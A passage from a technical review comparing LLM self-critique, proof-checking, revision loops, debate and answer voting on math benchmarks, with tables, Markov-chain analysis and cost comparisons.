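| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Half of GPT-5-mini's supposed false alarms were real critical errors. For example, one proof that received full marks depends on the claim that, beyond some point, no perfect power lies strictly between two consecutive squares. The stated reason is that the relevant intervals become shorter than 1 and so cannot contain a whole number. GPT-5-mini flagged this step on the grounds that a short interval can still contain a whole number. The claim is also false, since the cube of any whole number that is not a square lies strictly between two consecutive squares, as 27 lies between 25 and 36.

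If half of GPT-5-mini's false alarms were like this, its actual false-alarm rate on the 1,000 proofs would be about 8% instead of 15%. Human graders also make errors in other collections. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human labels in another large set of proofs are 90.4% accurate. gpt-oss-120B agreed with those labels 87.7% of the time, which leaves little room to measure a better checker.

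The review has its own weaknesses. The method's inventors did it on small samples and focused on rejected proofs that the graders had marked correct. They looked less closely for grading errors that would count against the method. They also seem to have misjudged at least one complaint. In a problem about which students love which, a proof assumes that a certain function merely rearranges the students in a core group, so that each of them loves exactly one student. Qwen3-30B-A3B flagged this assumption as a flaw. The reviewers called the proof correct and the complaint a misunderstanding, but the complaint is sound. Two students who each love both themselves and the other fit the proof's definition of a core group, yet each loves two students. The count of 18 nonsensical complaints may therefore be slightly too high.

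Even so, the gap between the models is large. The any-flaw rule needs critics whose reported flaws are usually real. Extra checks by GPT-5-mini or a stronger model mostly find real problems, while those by a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B also produce many baseless objections to correct proofs. The rule still raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's balanced F1 from 0.52 to 0.79, because a single check caught so few errors. Catching more errors could be worth rejecting some correct proofs for someone who can generate more, but not for someone grading students.

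### Flaws that no judge reports

Rejecting on any reported flaw can't catch a bad proof if no critic reports a flaw. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied how often critics all miss a problem, using feedback on code rather than proofs. Fourteen language models wrote advice for students on 366 faulty Python programs, and the same models then judged whether each piece of advice was valid. Human experts labeled the advice from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

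Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid advice but caught less than 25% of the invalid advice. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. A judge with this bias can still have high overall accuracy, because one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid advice, 53.5%, but it also rejected the most valid advice, about 16%.

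A majority vote of the fourteen judges caught 19.2% of the invalid advice. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, and the group still accepted 95.5% of the valid advice. More than two-thirds of the invalid advice still got through, however. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the method still depends on human checking.

Rejecting an item whenever at least one judge objected would not have solved the problem. 26% of the invalid items got past all fourteen judges, so this rule could have caught at most 74%. If each judge had independently caught 20% of the invalid items, at least one would have objected to about 96% of them. The rule would probably also have rejected a large share of good advice, since all fourteen judges correctly approved only 58% of the valid items, although some of the remaining 42% had missing verdicts rather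 than objections.

### When a missing verdict counts as a rejection

Missing verdicts can make a strict rule useless. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system to work on an open problem about codes that survive the erasure of part of a conversation. The system accepted a proof only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it, and it treated an error or an unreadable reply as a rejection. Claude gave no usable verdict on ten of the twelve proofs that reached this stage, so the system could not have accepted those ten whatever the other two models concluded. It reported these outcomes in the same way as unanimous rejections on the merits, and nothing alerted the people running it to the problem.

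The strict rule had one apparent benefit. Gemini approved three proofs that claimed to settle the problem, and GPT rejected all three, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have reported a solution three times. However, no expert has examined those proofs, and Xu and colleagues note that a second check by Gemini might also have rejected them.

They propose recording abstentions separately from rejections and alerting the operator when one occurs. The four-judge veto in Jain and colleagues' study already avoids part of the problem because it counts only explicit objections. About 9.7% of the verdicts in that study were missing at first, which distorted the majority vote considerably but barely affected the veto.

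### Solving problems with a stricter check

A better checker should also help a model solve problems, since it can send flawed drafts back for revision. Huang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the 2025 olympiad, using a critique-and-revise loop similar to Huang and Yang's, and graded the final proofs themselves. The token counts below weight input tokens less than output tokens, in line with their lower price.

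| Problem | No checking | Twelve checks of the whole proof | Four progressive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 42) | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Tokens used | 129,000 | 1,310,000 | 985,000 |

The progressive method gained nine points but used nearly eight times the tokens. It also beat twelve full readings while using a quarter fewer tokens. But the whole gain came from Problems 1 and 3. On Problem 5, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking. The loop may have revised a nearly complete proof into a worse one, or the difference may be chance, since the table gives only one score per problem and method. The experiment also didn't test how the model would score if it used the same number of tokens on fresh attempts.

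Huang and colleagues also tested the twelve very hard contest problems of MathArena Apex 2025, running each setting three times and comparing final answers with a key. Accuracy rose over successive revisions with both checking methods, and the progressive one used fewer tokens. The loop changed some correct solutions into wrong ones, but the gains outweighed these losses.

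## Contest answers after eighty rounds of weak critique

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* that a critique-and-revise loop can improve answers even when individual critiques are unreliable. If each round is even slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, enough rounds will leave most answers right, and a vote over many separate runs will pick out the correct answer.

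The test used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters, trained on the output of a model with about 600 billion.

### A loop with no exit

The model first solves the problem. Each later round takes two calls. In the first, the model checks its solution step by step and writes a short report ending in a verdict. In the second, it reads the problem, its solution and the report, and is prompted to write a corrected solution. The model revises its solution and the loop continues whatever the verdict. Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline, by contrast, stops when a solution passes five checks in a row.

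Liu and colleagues ran 64 separate copies of the loop, or chains, on each hard problem for up to eighty rounds. They then took the most common of the 640 answers that the chains gave in their last ten rounds.

One of the paper's examples shows that even a poor critique can be useful. The problem asks for the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners of a certain pentagon, which is 38 + 19√3, or about 70.91. The model's solution gave 38 + 21√3, about 74.37. The critique rejected this after miscalculating the total at the point (10, 10) as 70.07, which is below the true minimum. The correct total there is about 71.8, which is still less than 74.37, so the verdict was right. The model then revised its answer to 38 + 19√3, despite stating in the same argument that this value is impossible to reach in the pentagon. The answer counted as correct because AIME scores only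 the final number, though an olympiad grader would have rejected the reasoning.

### Where two small rates lead

Let p_IC be the probability that a round turns an incorrect answer into a correct one, and p_CI the probability that it does the reverse. Liu and colleagues assume that, for a given problem, both stay the same in every round and that nothing matters except whether the current answer is correct. The loop is then a two-state Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. If x_n is the share of chains with a correct answer after n rounds, then

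x_(n+1) = (1 − p_CI) · x_n + p_IC · (1 − x_n).

The first term counts correct answers that survive the round, and the second counts wrong answers that the round repairs. The share stops changing when repairs balance losses, that is, when p_IC · (1 − x) = p_CI · x. Solving for x gives the long-run share:

x* = p_IC / (p_IC + p_CI).

Each round multiplies the distance from x* by λ = 1 − p_IC − p_CI, so

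x_n = x* + λⁿ · (x_0 − x*).

Suppose a round repairs a wrong answer 5% of the time and spoils a correct one 2% of the time. Then x* = 0.05/0.07, or about 71%, and λ = 0.93.

| Rounds | Correct, if all start wrong | Correct, if all start correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 37% | 85% |
| 20 | 55% | 78% |
| 40 | 68% | 73% |
| 80 | 71% | 72% |

The long-run share of correct chains depends only on the ratio of the two rates, but how quickly chains approach it depends on their sum. If both rates were ten times smaller, the long-run share would still be 71%, but only 31% of chains that started wrong would be correct after eighty rounds.

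Very weak critiques can produce rates like these. Suppose a model detects only 30% of its wrong solutions and repairs 10% of those, and its revisions of the other 70% happen to succeed 3% of the time. Then p_IC is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 5%.

The loop also has to preserve correct answers. If the model ignored its previous solution and started afresh every round, with probability p of success, then p_IC would be p, p_CI would be 1 − p, and the long-run share of correct answers would be p, the same as for a single attempt. The gain in the example comes from the difference between how often the model keeps a correct answer (98% of rounds) and how often it corrects a wrong one (5%).

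### Results on sixty AIME problems

The test set was the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests. Answer voting over 128 attempts failed on nine of the problems. The loop, followed by a vote, solved five of those nine.

| Problem | First answers correct | Correct in last ten rounds | Vote after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, side of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | correct |
| 2024, circles in a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | correct |
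| 2024, rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | wrong |
| 2024, crossings of two graphs | 0% | 0% | wrong |
| 2025, sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | correct |
| 2025, disk cut by random segments | 7.5% | 20.0% | correct |
| 2025, function with tied minima | 3.8% | 6.3% | wrong |
| 2025, sums of three cubes | 0.6% | 0% | wrong |
| 2025, pentagon | 0% | 25.2% | correct |

The pentagon result is the most striking because none of the first attempts were correct. That problem also took the longest, and its share of correct answers was still rising after eighty rounds.

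Across all 60 problems, the average accuracy of a single chain rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 contest and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 contest. The nine hard problems account for about 4.0 of the 6.5 points gained in 2024 and about 2.4 of the 9.0 gained in 2025. The rest came from problems that voting could already solve, where the loop made individual chains more reliable.

The five-pass pipeline solved two of the same nine problems. It gives up after ten failed checks in a row, and Liu and colleagues found that this often ended the search before the model had found the answer. As a result, giving up did more harm than accepting wrong solutions, which the pipeline did on at least one problem.

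### How an overconfident checker locks in a wrong answer

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues analyze a version of the five-pass pipeline that runs until it accepts a solution. Let a be the probability that one check passes a wrong solution, and r the probability that revising a rejected wrong solution makes it correct. They prove that if a⁵ ≥ r, a run that starts from a wrong solution has at most a 50% chance of ending with a correct one.

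In each round, a wrong solution passes all five checks with probability a⁵, and the process ends. It is rejected and repaired with probability (1 − a⁵) · r, which is smaller than a⁵ whenever the condition holds. The process is therefore more likely to accept a wrong solution than to reach a correct one.

The full formula also needs b, the probability that a check passes a correct solution, and k, the probability that a correct solution stays correct when the model revises it after a mistaken rejection. The probability of ending correct is

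(1 − a⁵) · b⁵ · r / [a⁵ · (1 − (1 − b⁵) · k) + (1 − a⁵) · b⁵ · r].

With b = k = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the process ends correctly only 36% of the time if the checker passes 60% of wrong solutions, but 82% of the time if it passes 40%. An exit rule can therefore do better than an endless loop when the checker is good enough, because it keeps later revisions from making correct answers wrong. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy approaches 100% with a perfect checker.

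These figures assume that the five checks err independently. If each check passes 40% of wrong solutions and all five always agree, the loop would accept 40% of wrong solutions each round instead of 1%, and the chance of ending correct would fall from 82% to about 7%. The endless loop avoids this problem because it never accepts anything, but it needs another way to choose an answer.

### Why a vote can succeed when most answers are wrong

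Liu and colleagues choose the final answer by voting across chains. When p_IC exceeds p_CI, more than half of the answers are eventually correct, and Condorcet's theorem applies to the vote if the chains are independent. But a slight advantage helps little. With p_IC = 0.05 and p_CI = 0.045, 52.6% of answers are correct in the long run, and more than half of 64 chains would be correct only about 62% of the time.

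The actual votes did better than this reasoning implies. In three of the five problems the loop solved, fewer than half of the final answers were correct. On the disk problem, the share settled early at 20%, which implies that a round was about four times as likely to spoil a correct answer as to repair a wrong one. The correct answer still won the vote because the wrong answers were split among different numbers. If the 80% that were wrong were spread evenly over ten numbers, for example, each would get only 8% of the vote.

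Voting fails if one wrong answer is popular. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" because more votes make the model's most probable answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?* that predicting the result requires knowing which answers agree with each other, as well as what share are correct. In the hexagon problem, 18% of the first answers were correct and voting still failed, so some wrong answer must have been at least as common as the correct one.

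Wrong answers often cluster in this way. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied sets of 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models in which the most common answer was wrong. Simulated sets with wrong answers spread evenly over the options reproduced only 34–55% of the observed agreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the figures for the largest model imply that about 87% of the answers in a set whose most common answer was wrong were the same wrong option, compared with under 40% if wrong answers had been spread evenly.

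On AIME problems, the same model's winning wrong answer had about three times the share it would have had if wrong answers were spread evenly. Much of this clustering is specific to the question. When the researchers used the other sets of answers to a question to estimate which wrong answers the model preferred, those preferences reproduced 59–78% of the agreement on AIME and 81–93% on GPQA. A second set of 50 answers would therefore often repeat the first set's mistake.

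High agreement is not a reliable warning sign either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and grouped the results by how much each model's answers agreed. In the group with the most agreement, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model.

Voting also requires a single correct answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) analyzes problems that have several. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are valid, split equally between two forms, and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. Each valid form gets 30% of the votes, so the wrong answer wins, and more votes make this more certain. On an olympiad proof, the endless loop would leave 640 different texts, with no matching answers to count.

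### Whether the rates stay constant

The Markov account treats all wrong answers alike. In practice, some may contain a slip that any rereading would catch, while others may rest on a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time. The model would then repair the easy ones early, and the repair rate would fall as the harder ones remained.

The model's predictions have mostly been accurate on whole datasets. Yang and colleagues, who derived the same recurrence two months before Liu and colleagues, estimated the two rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones across eight models and eight datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, accuracy still approached the same final level. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted a 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy on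 five mathematics tests with an average error of 2.88 percentage points.

But Liu and colleagues' argument depends on the rates being constant for each problem, and a good fit to average accuracy is weak evidence of that. If the loop always solved half of the problems and never solved the other half, average accuracy would settle at 50%, just as it would if the loop solved every problem half the time in the long run. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate rates for individual questions and found the estimates too unstable to use, so they averaged them over each dataset.

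Reitich (2026) tested the no-memory assumption in *Correction and Corruption*. A Mistral model solved a problem, solved it again after seeing a Llama model's worked solution, and passed the result to a Qwen model for checking and repair. If the last answer's correctness depends only on whether the middle answer was correct, multiplying the probabilities for the two steps should predict the change from first answer to last. The prediction was off by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the sample, and by up to 13 in one group of problems. That is a reasonable approximation for two steps, but over eighty rounds even small errors in the rates could add up.

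More direct evidence of memory comes from the loop that Samanta and colleagues studied, where models rejected a growing share of the remaining correct answers. Approved answers leave that loop, so the correct answers still in it are mostly ones that the model has already wrongly rejected. The share could therefore grow without the models' judgment getting worse, but its growth does suggest that a model that rejects a correct answer once is likely to reject it again, contrary to the assumption that only correctness matters. Answers do not leave Liu and colleagues' loop, which avoids this filtering, though a model could still repeatedly spoil the same kinds of correct answers.

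### When more rounds lower accuracy

Having p_IC above p_CI is not enough to make a loop worthwhile. The starting accuracy must also be below the long-run share, or the loop will lower it. Reitich expresses the condition for a single round as

p_IC > p_CI · x_0 / (1 − x_0).

At a starting accuracy of 75%, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate for accuracy to rise. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times the damage rate, because there are few wrong answers to repair.

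*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports on two models that revised their answers once. Each repaired 35% of its wrong answers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Correct answers spoiled | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
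| Long-run share implied | 65% | 87% |
| Change after one round | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model was more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a correct one to a wrong one. It still lost accuracy, because it started with a higher share of correct answers than repeated revision would sustain in the long run. Across 29 open models, one revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal reasoning).

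The wording of the request also changes the rates. On BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to revise the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral one did the least harm. Pushing the models harder to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Liu and colleagues' request for a "corrected solution" implies that something is wrong, so it is not neutral.

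He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, followed the decline over longer conversations. They asked a question and then sent the same challenge, such as "Are you sure?", nine times. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, that challenge lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.4% to as little as 36.4%. The fitted Markov chain implied an eventual 25.8%, an extrapolation well beyond anything they observed. When they repeated the question without a challenge as a control, accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points.

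On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10%, repeated challenges raised accuracy by about two points. He and colleagues suggest that the model may have been switching answers at random, which can help on a multiple-choice test when the starting score is below chance. Random switching can't explain the AIME results, because with a thousand possible answers it would almost never bring 64 chains to the same correct number.

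### A replication, and the cost

In *Population-Evolve*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) reran the loop on the same 8-billion-parameter model for 32 rounds. Accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 16 chains, rose from 75.0% to 85.4%, which confirms the main gain. They also tested two other small models and two more contest collections. The table below shows each model's average score across all three collections, both for one chain of 32 rounds and for a vote over 64 first answers.

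| Model | Single answer | Vote over 64 answers | One chain of 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.5% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 69.3% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 87.9% |

Running the loop for 32 rounds takes 65 calls, nearly the same as the 64 needed for counting answers, although the calls may differ in length. For two of the three models, the loop was hardly better than counting answers. The loop is also much slower, because each call must finish before the next can start, while the 64 answers can all be drawn at once.

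Liu and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. A single chain of eighty rounds takes 161 calls per problem and averaged about 86% over the two contests. Voting over 128 first answers solved 51 of the 60 problems, or 85%. The advantage was larger when they voted across 64 chains, but that takes about 10,300 calls per problem, some eighty times as many as the 128-answer vote.

Drawing 10,300 first answers and taking the most common one would probably not have closed the gap on the hard problems. When the model's most probable answer is wrong, more votes only make it more likely to win, and the loop succeeded by changing which answer was most common. Liu and colleagues did not compare the loop with other uses of the same 10,300 calls, such as drawing thousands of answers and having the model check each one. On four of the five problems the loop solved, at least 6% of first answers were already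 correct, so a method that could recognize them would not have needed eighty rounds of revision.

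## Critique compared with drawing more answers at equal cost

Critique loops generate far more text than a single answer, and more text raises accuracy even when none of it is criticism. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, puts a typical single answer at about 300 tokens, three rounds of self-criticism at 1,600, and a two-round debate among three copies of a model at 2,500. When a loop beats a single answer, the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the critiques. A fair test gives answer voting the same number of tokens, so three rounds of self-criticism would be compared with a vote over about five answers.

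### An early comparison at a fixed budget

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared seven strategies, including answer voting, using models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. It tested them on 100 questions from each dataset, with up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting usually performed best. In debates between copies of a model, the answers grew more alike with every round, so later rounds added little variety.

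One exception was Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 did much better when it searched through partial solutions and dropped those it judged hopeless than when it used voting. Simple arithmetic is enough to check a partial solution, which may be why self-critique worked for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did much worse with the same method than with voting.

The study also tested Reflexion, in which a model answers a question and then judges its own answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it writes a reflection on the mistake and tries again. Reflexion beat voting only when it used an answer key to judge the answers. GPT-4's error rates show that it judged its own answers too leniently to replace the key.

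| Dataset | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.1% | 8.9% |
| TheoremQA (university-level problems) | 23.2% | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| CommonSenseQA | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| HotpotQA | 2.9% | 0.6% |

GPT-4 gave each verdict as a single word, but letting it reason first raised its accuracy by less than one point on a set of 160 answers.

Wang and colleagues reported no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that with 100 questions, a measured difference between two methods is uncertain by 3 to 8 percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences in question.

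### Seven methods against a vote

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with error bars, using three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For every question, the model also wrote 16 independent answers. Mirzaei sampled smaller groups of these answers to measure how accurate voting is at different token counts, then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens. The token count included critiques, reflections and debate messages. No method had access to the answer key.

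Chain of thought, where the model works step by step, and Plan-and-Solve, where it writes a plan first, each produce only one answer. Self-Refine runs three rounds of critique and rewriting. Reflexion lets the model decide whether to retry, so Mirzaei added a version that forces three retries. In best-of-N, the model writes eight answers and picks one. In the debate, three copies of the model argue for two rounds and then vote.

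The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of an equal-cost vote, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and dataset. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model.

| Method | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH-500 | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH-500 | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
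| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-N | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |

In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting and ten were reliably worse. Two of the ten survive a stricter correction across all 36: best-of-N with the 3B model on MATH-500, and forced Reflexion with the 7B model on MATH-500. (Parts of the paper give totals of 28 comparisons and six reliably worse results, which cover only the two smaller models.)

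Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-N all have the model inspect its own work, and all 18 of their comparisons were negative. This is weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments, because methods tested on the same model and dataset share questions and sampled answers. Mirzaei also chose this grouping after seeing the results. The grouping chosen beforehand included debate instead of best-of-N, and all 16 of its comparisons were also negative.

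In five of the six settings, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single chain of thought while using about five or six times as many tokens. Rewriting the answers after critique either changed few of them or corrected as many as it made wrong.

A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some of the longer MATH-500 solutions, which complicates the results. A single unfinished answer counts as wrong, but a vote can still be correct if enough of its answers are complete. Mirzaei therefore repeated the 7B comparison on the 109 questions for which every method and every sampled answer gave a readable result. On these questions, best-of-N was significantly better than voting, by 2.7 points, while Self-Refine was still 4.5 points worse than voting. The token limit may therefore explain why best-of-N lost to voting on the full set at this size, although the 109 questions are easier than the full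 set.

### Choosing or counting among the same answers

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because counting can use the same eight answers that the model chose from, so only the final step differs. The last two columns below, derived from Mirzaei's percentages, give the number of questions that only one of the two approaches got right.

| Model and test | Model chooses | Counting | Only the model right | Only the count right |
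|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 2 | 4 |

Counting scored higher by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points with the largest, where the difference is no longer significant. On MATH-500, the gap first grew to 17.3 points with the 3B model, although Mirzaei describes it as shrinking steadily with model size.

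The gap closed mainly because the 7B model usually picked the same answer as counting. When they differed and one was right, counting was still right more often. Mirzaei predicts that larger models will match counting but not beat it, unless training makes them better judges. But the 7B evidence consists of eleven questions, too few to show whether the model's judgment had improved.

The model also had little chance to judge well. The prompt asked only for the number of the best solution, so the model could not work through the candidates in writing. The 1.5B model chose the first candidate about three-quarters of the time. The proof checkers in earlier sections wrote detailed critiques before giving a verdict, so these results are weaker evidence about them.

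### A method that never ran

With the smallest model, Reflexion never retried. The model labeled all 300 of its answers correct, including 120 that were wrong, so its catch rate was zero. Reflexion scored better than most other methods only because it was effectively producing a single answer, with little more compute than answering once. With the 3B model, it stopped immediately on 77% of GSM8K questions but on only 31% of MATH-500 questions.

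Reflexion would have looked like one of the better methods for small models if judged only by final accuracy. Forcing it to retry lowered its accuracy on both tests, even though it used several times as many tokens. Mirzaei recommends that anyone evaluating such a method report how often its optional steps run.

### What debate adds to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. It represents a model's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After hearing from the other copies, the model adds one to an answer's count for each copy that gave it.

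Suppose the counts add up to A, the correct answer has share p, and the model then hears n answers. If the copies it hears from also give the correct answer with average probability p, the expected new share is

(A·p + n·p) / (A + n) = p.

For example, suppose a model has 6 of its 10 counts on the correct answer and receives five more answers. On average, three of them are correct, which gives 9 of 15 counts, still 60%. The share may rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. Debate therefore doesn't raise each copy's expected chance of being right, and the gain comes from the vote.

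This conclusion follows largely from how the theory represents belief. Each copy responds only to how many others gave each answer, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. Whether real models behave this way has to be tested. Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy across the copies stayed roughly flat over successive rounds, as the theory predicts.

On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% with a single answer, 76.9% with a vote over five answers, and 73.8% with the best form of debate. The gap between voting and debate comes from one arithmetic test. Without that test, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%. Debate used more computation than voting even where it matched voting's accuracy.

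Debate did much better when the researchers used the answer key to prevent correct answers from changing. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 82.9%. As with self-correction in 2023, the gain came from using the key to identify correct answers, which the models could not do reliably on their own.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a debate study, found the same pattern on 4,900 questions. The initial majority vote was 76.22% accurate. Accuracy rose to 77.35% when each model reconsidered its answer alone before the vote. Full debate also reached 77.35% but used 57% more tokens. Compared with solitary reconsideration, debate corrected 107 of the group's wrong answers and made 107 correct ones wrong.

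Reading the other copies' messages uses tokens that a model could use for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) tests models under a fixed token limit that covers both reading and writing. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 200-token question and seven 400-token messages leave a model about 1,000 tokens for reasoning. Across five open models and four tasks, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons with equal limits, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. With generous limits, the difference nearly disappeared.

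### Good feedback that goes unused

Even an accurate critique helps only if the model can act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this by giving models much better feedback than they could give themselves. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver could then try again, up to ten times. Because the process stopped at the first correct answer, more attempts could never lower accuracy.

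Three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, attempted nine tasks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. Their accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with what it would reach if it used all the valid feedback. The best models remained 15–25% below this target on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below it on GPQA. On multiplication with unfamiliar rules, no model exceeded 20% accuracy.

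The feedback still helped. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude had not fixed after ten rounds, and attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

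Jiang and colleagues call this "resistance", but the label also covers models that understood the feedback and lacked the skill to use it. But lack of skill cannot explain every case. On multiple-choice questions, a model could reach the right option by ruling out those already marked wrong, yet models often returned to the same one or two choices. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already tried gave better results, though still below the target. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained which errors persisted.

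*RefineBench* (2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models, including reasoning models, gained little over five rounds of unguided revision but improved considerably when given specific feedback. In an ordinary self-critique loop, the feedback is often wrong, and the model may not use it when it is right.

### Newer models and trained checkers

Mirzaei's models are small and date from 2024, so stronger models might make better use of critique. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found the opposite result with five newer open models, including Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2. It compared three, six or nine independent answers with the same number of successive steps, in which the model reviewed and continued its earlier work. The successive steps scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with successive steps and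 30.0% with voting among independent answers.

The two approaches had equal total budgets, but each independent answer had to fit within 4,096 tokens, while six successive critique steps could use up to 24,576 on one solution. On hard contest problems, much of critique's gain may come from finishing work that the limit had cut off. Critique's lead was smaller on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, at 1 to 3 points for Kimi-K2 and 11 to 15 for Qwen3-235B. The paper also reports two different scores for some settings, up to ten points apart.

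*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports large gains from revising several answers and then voting, but it equalizes the number of initial answers, not the total computation, so it doesn't show that revision beats drawing more answers with the same computation. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to guide revision, comes closer to a fair comparison. On AIME 2024 it scored 90.0%, compared with 90.6% for a vote over 20 answers, and took 12% less time. A version that explores several lines of revision matched the vote's accuracy in 61% less time.

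Mirzaei's comparisons also go no higher than the compute needed to generate 16 answers. With much more compute, the eighty-round loop solved AIME problems that a vote over 128 answers could not. None of these studies tests the strongest models of 2026.

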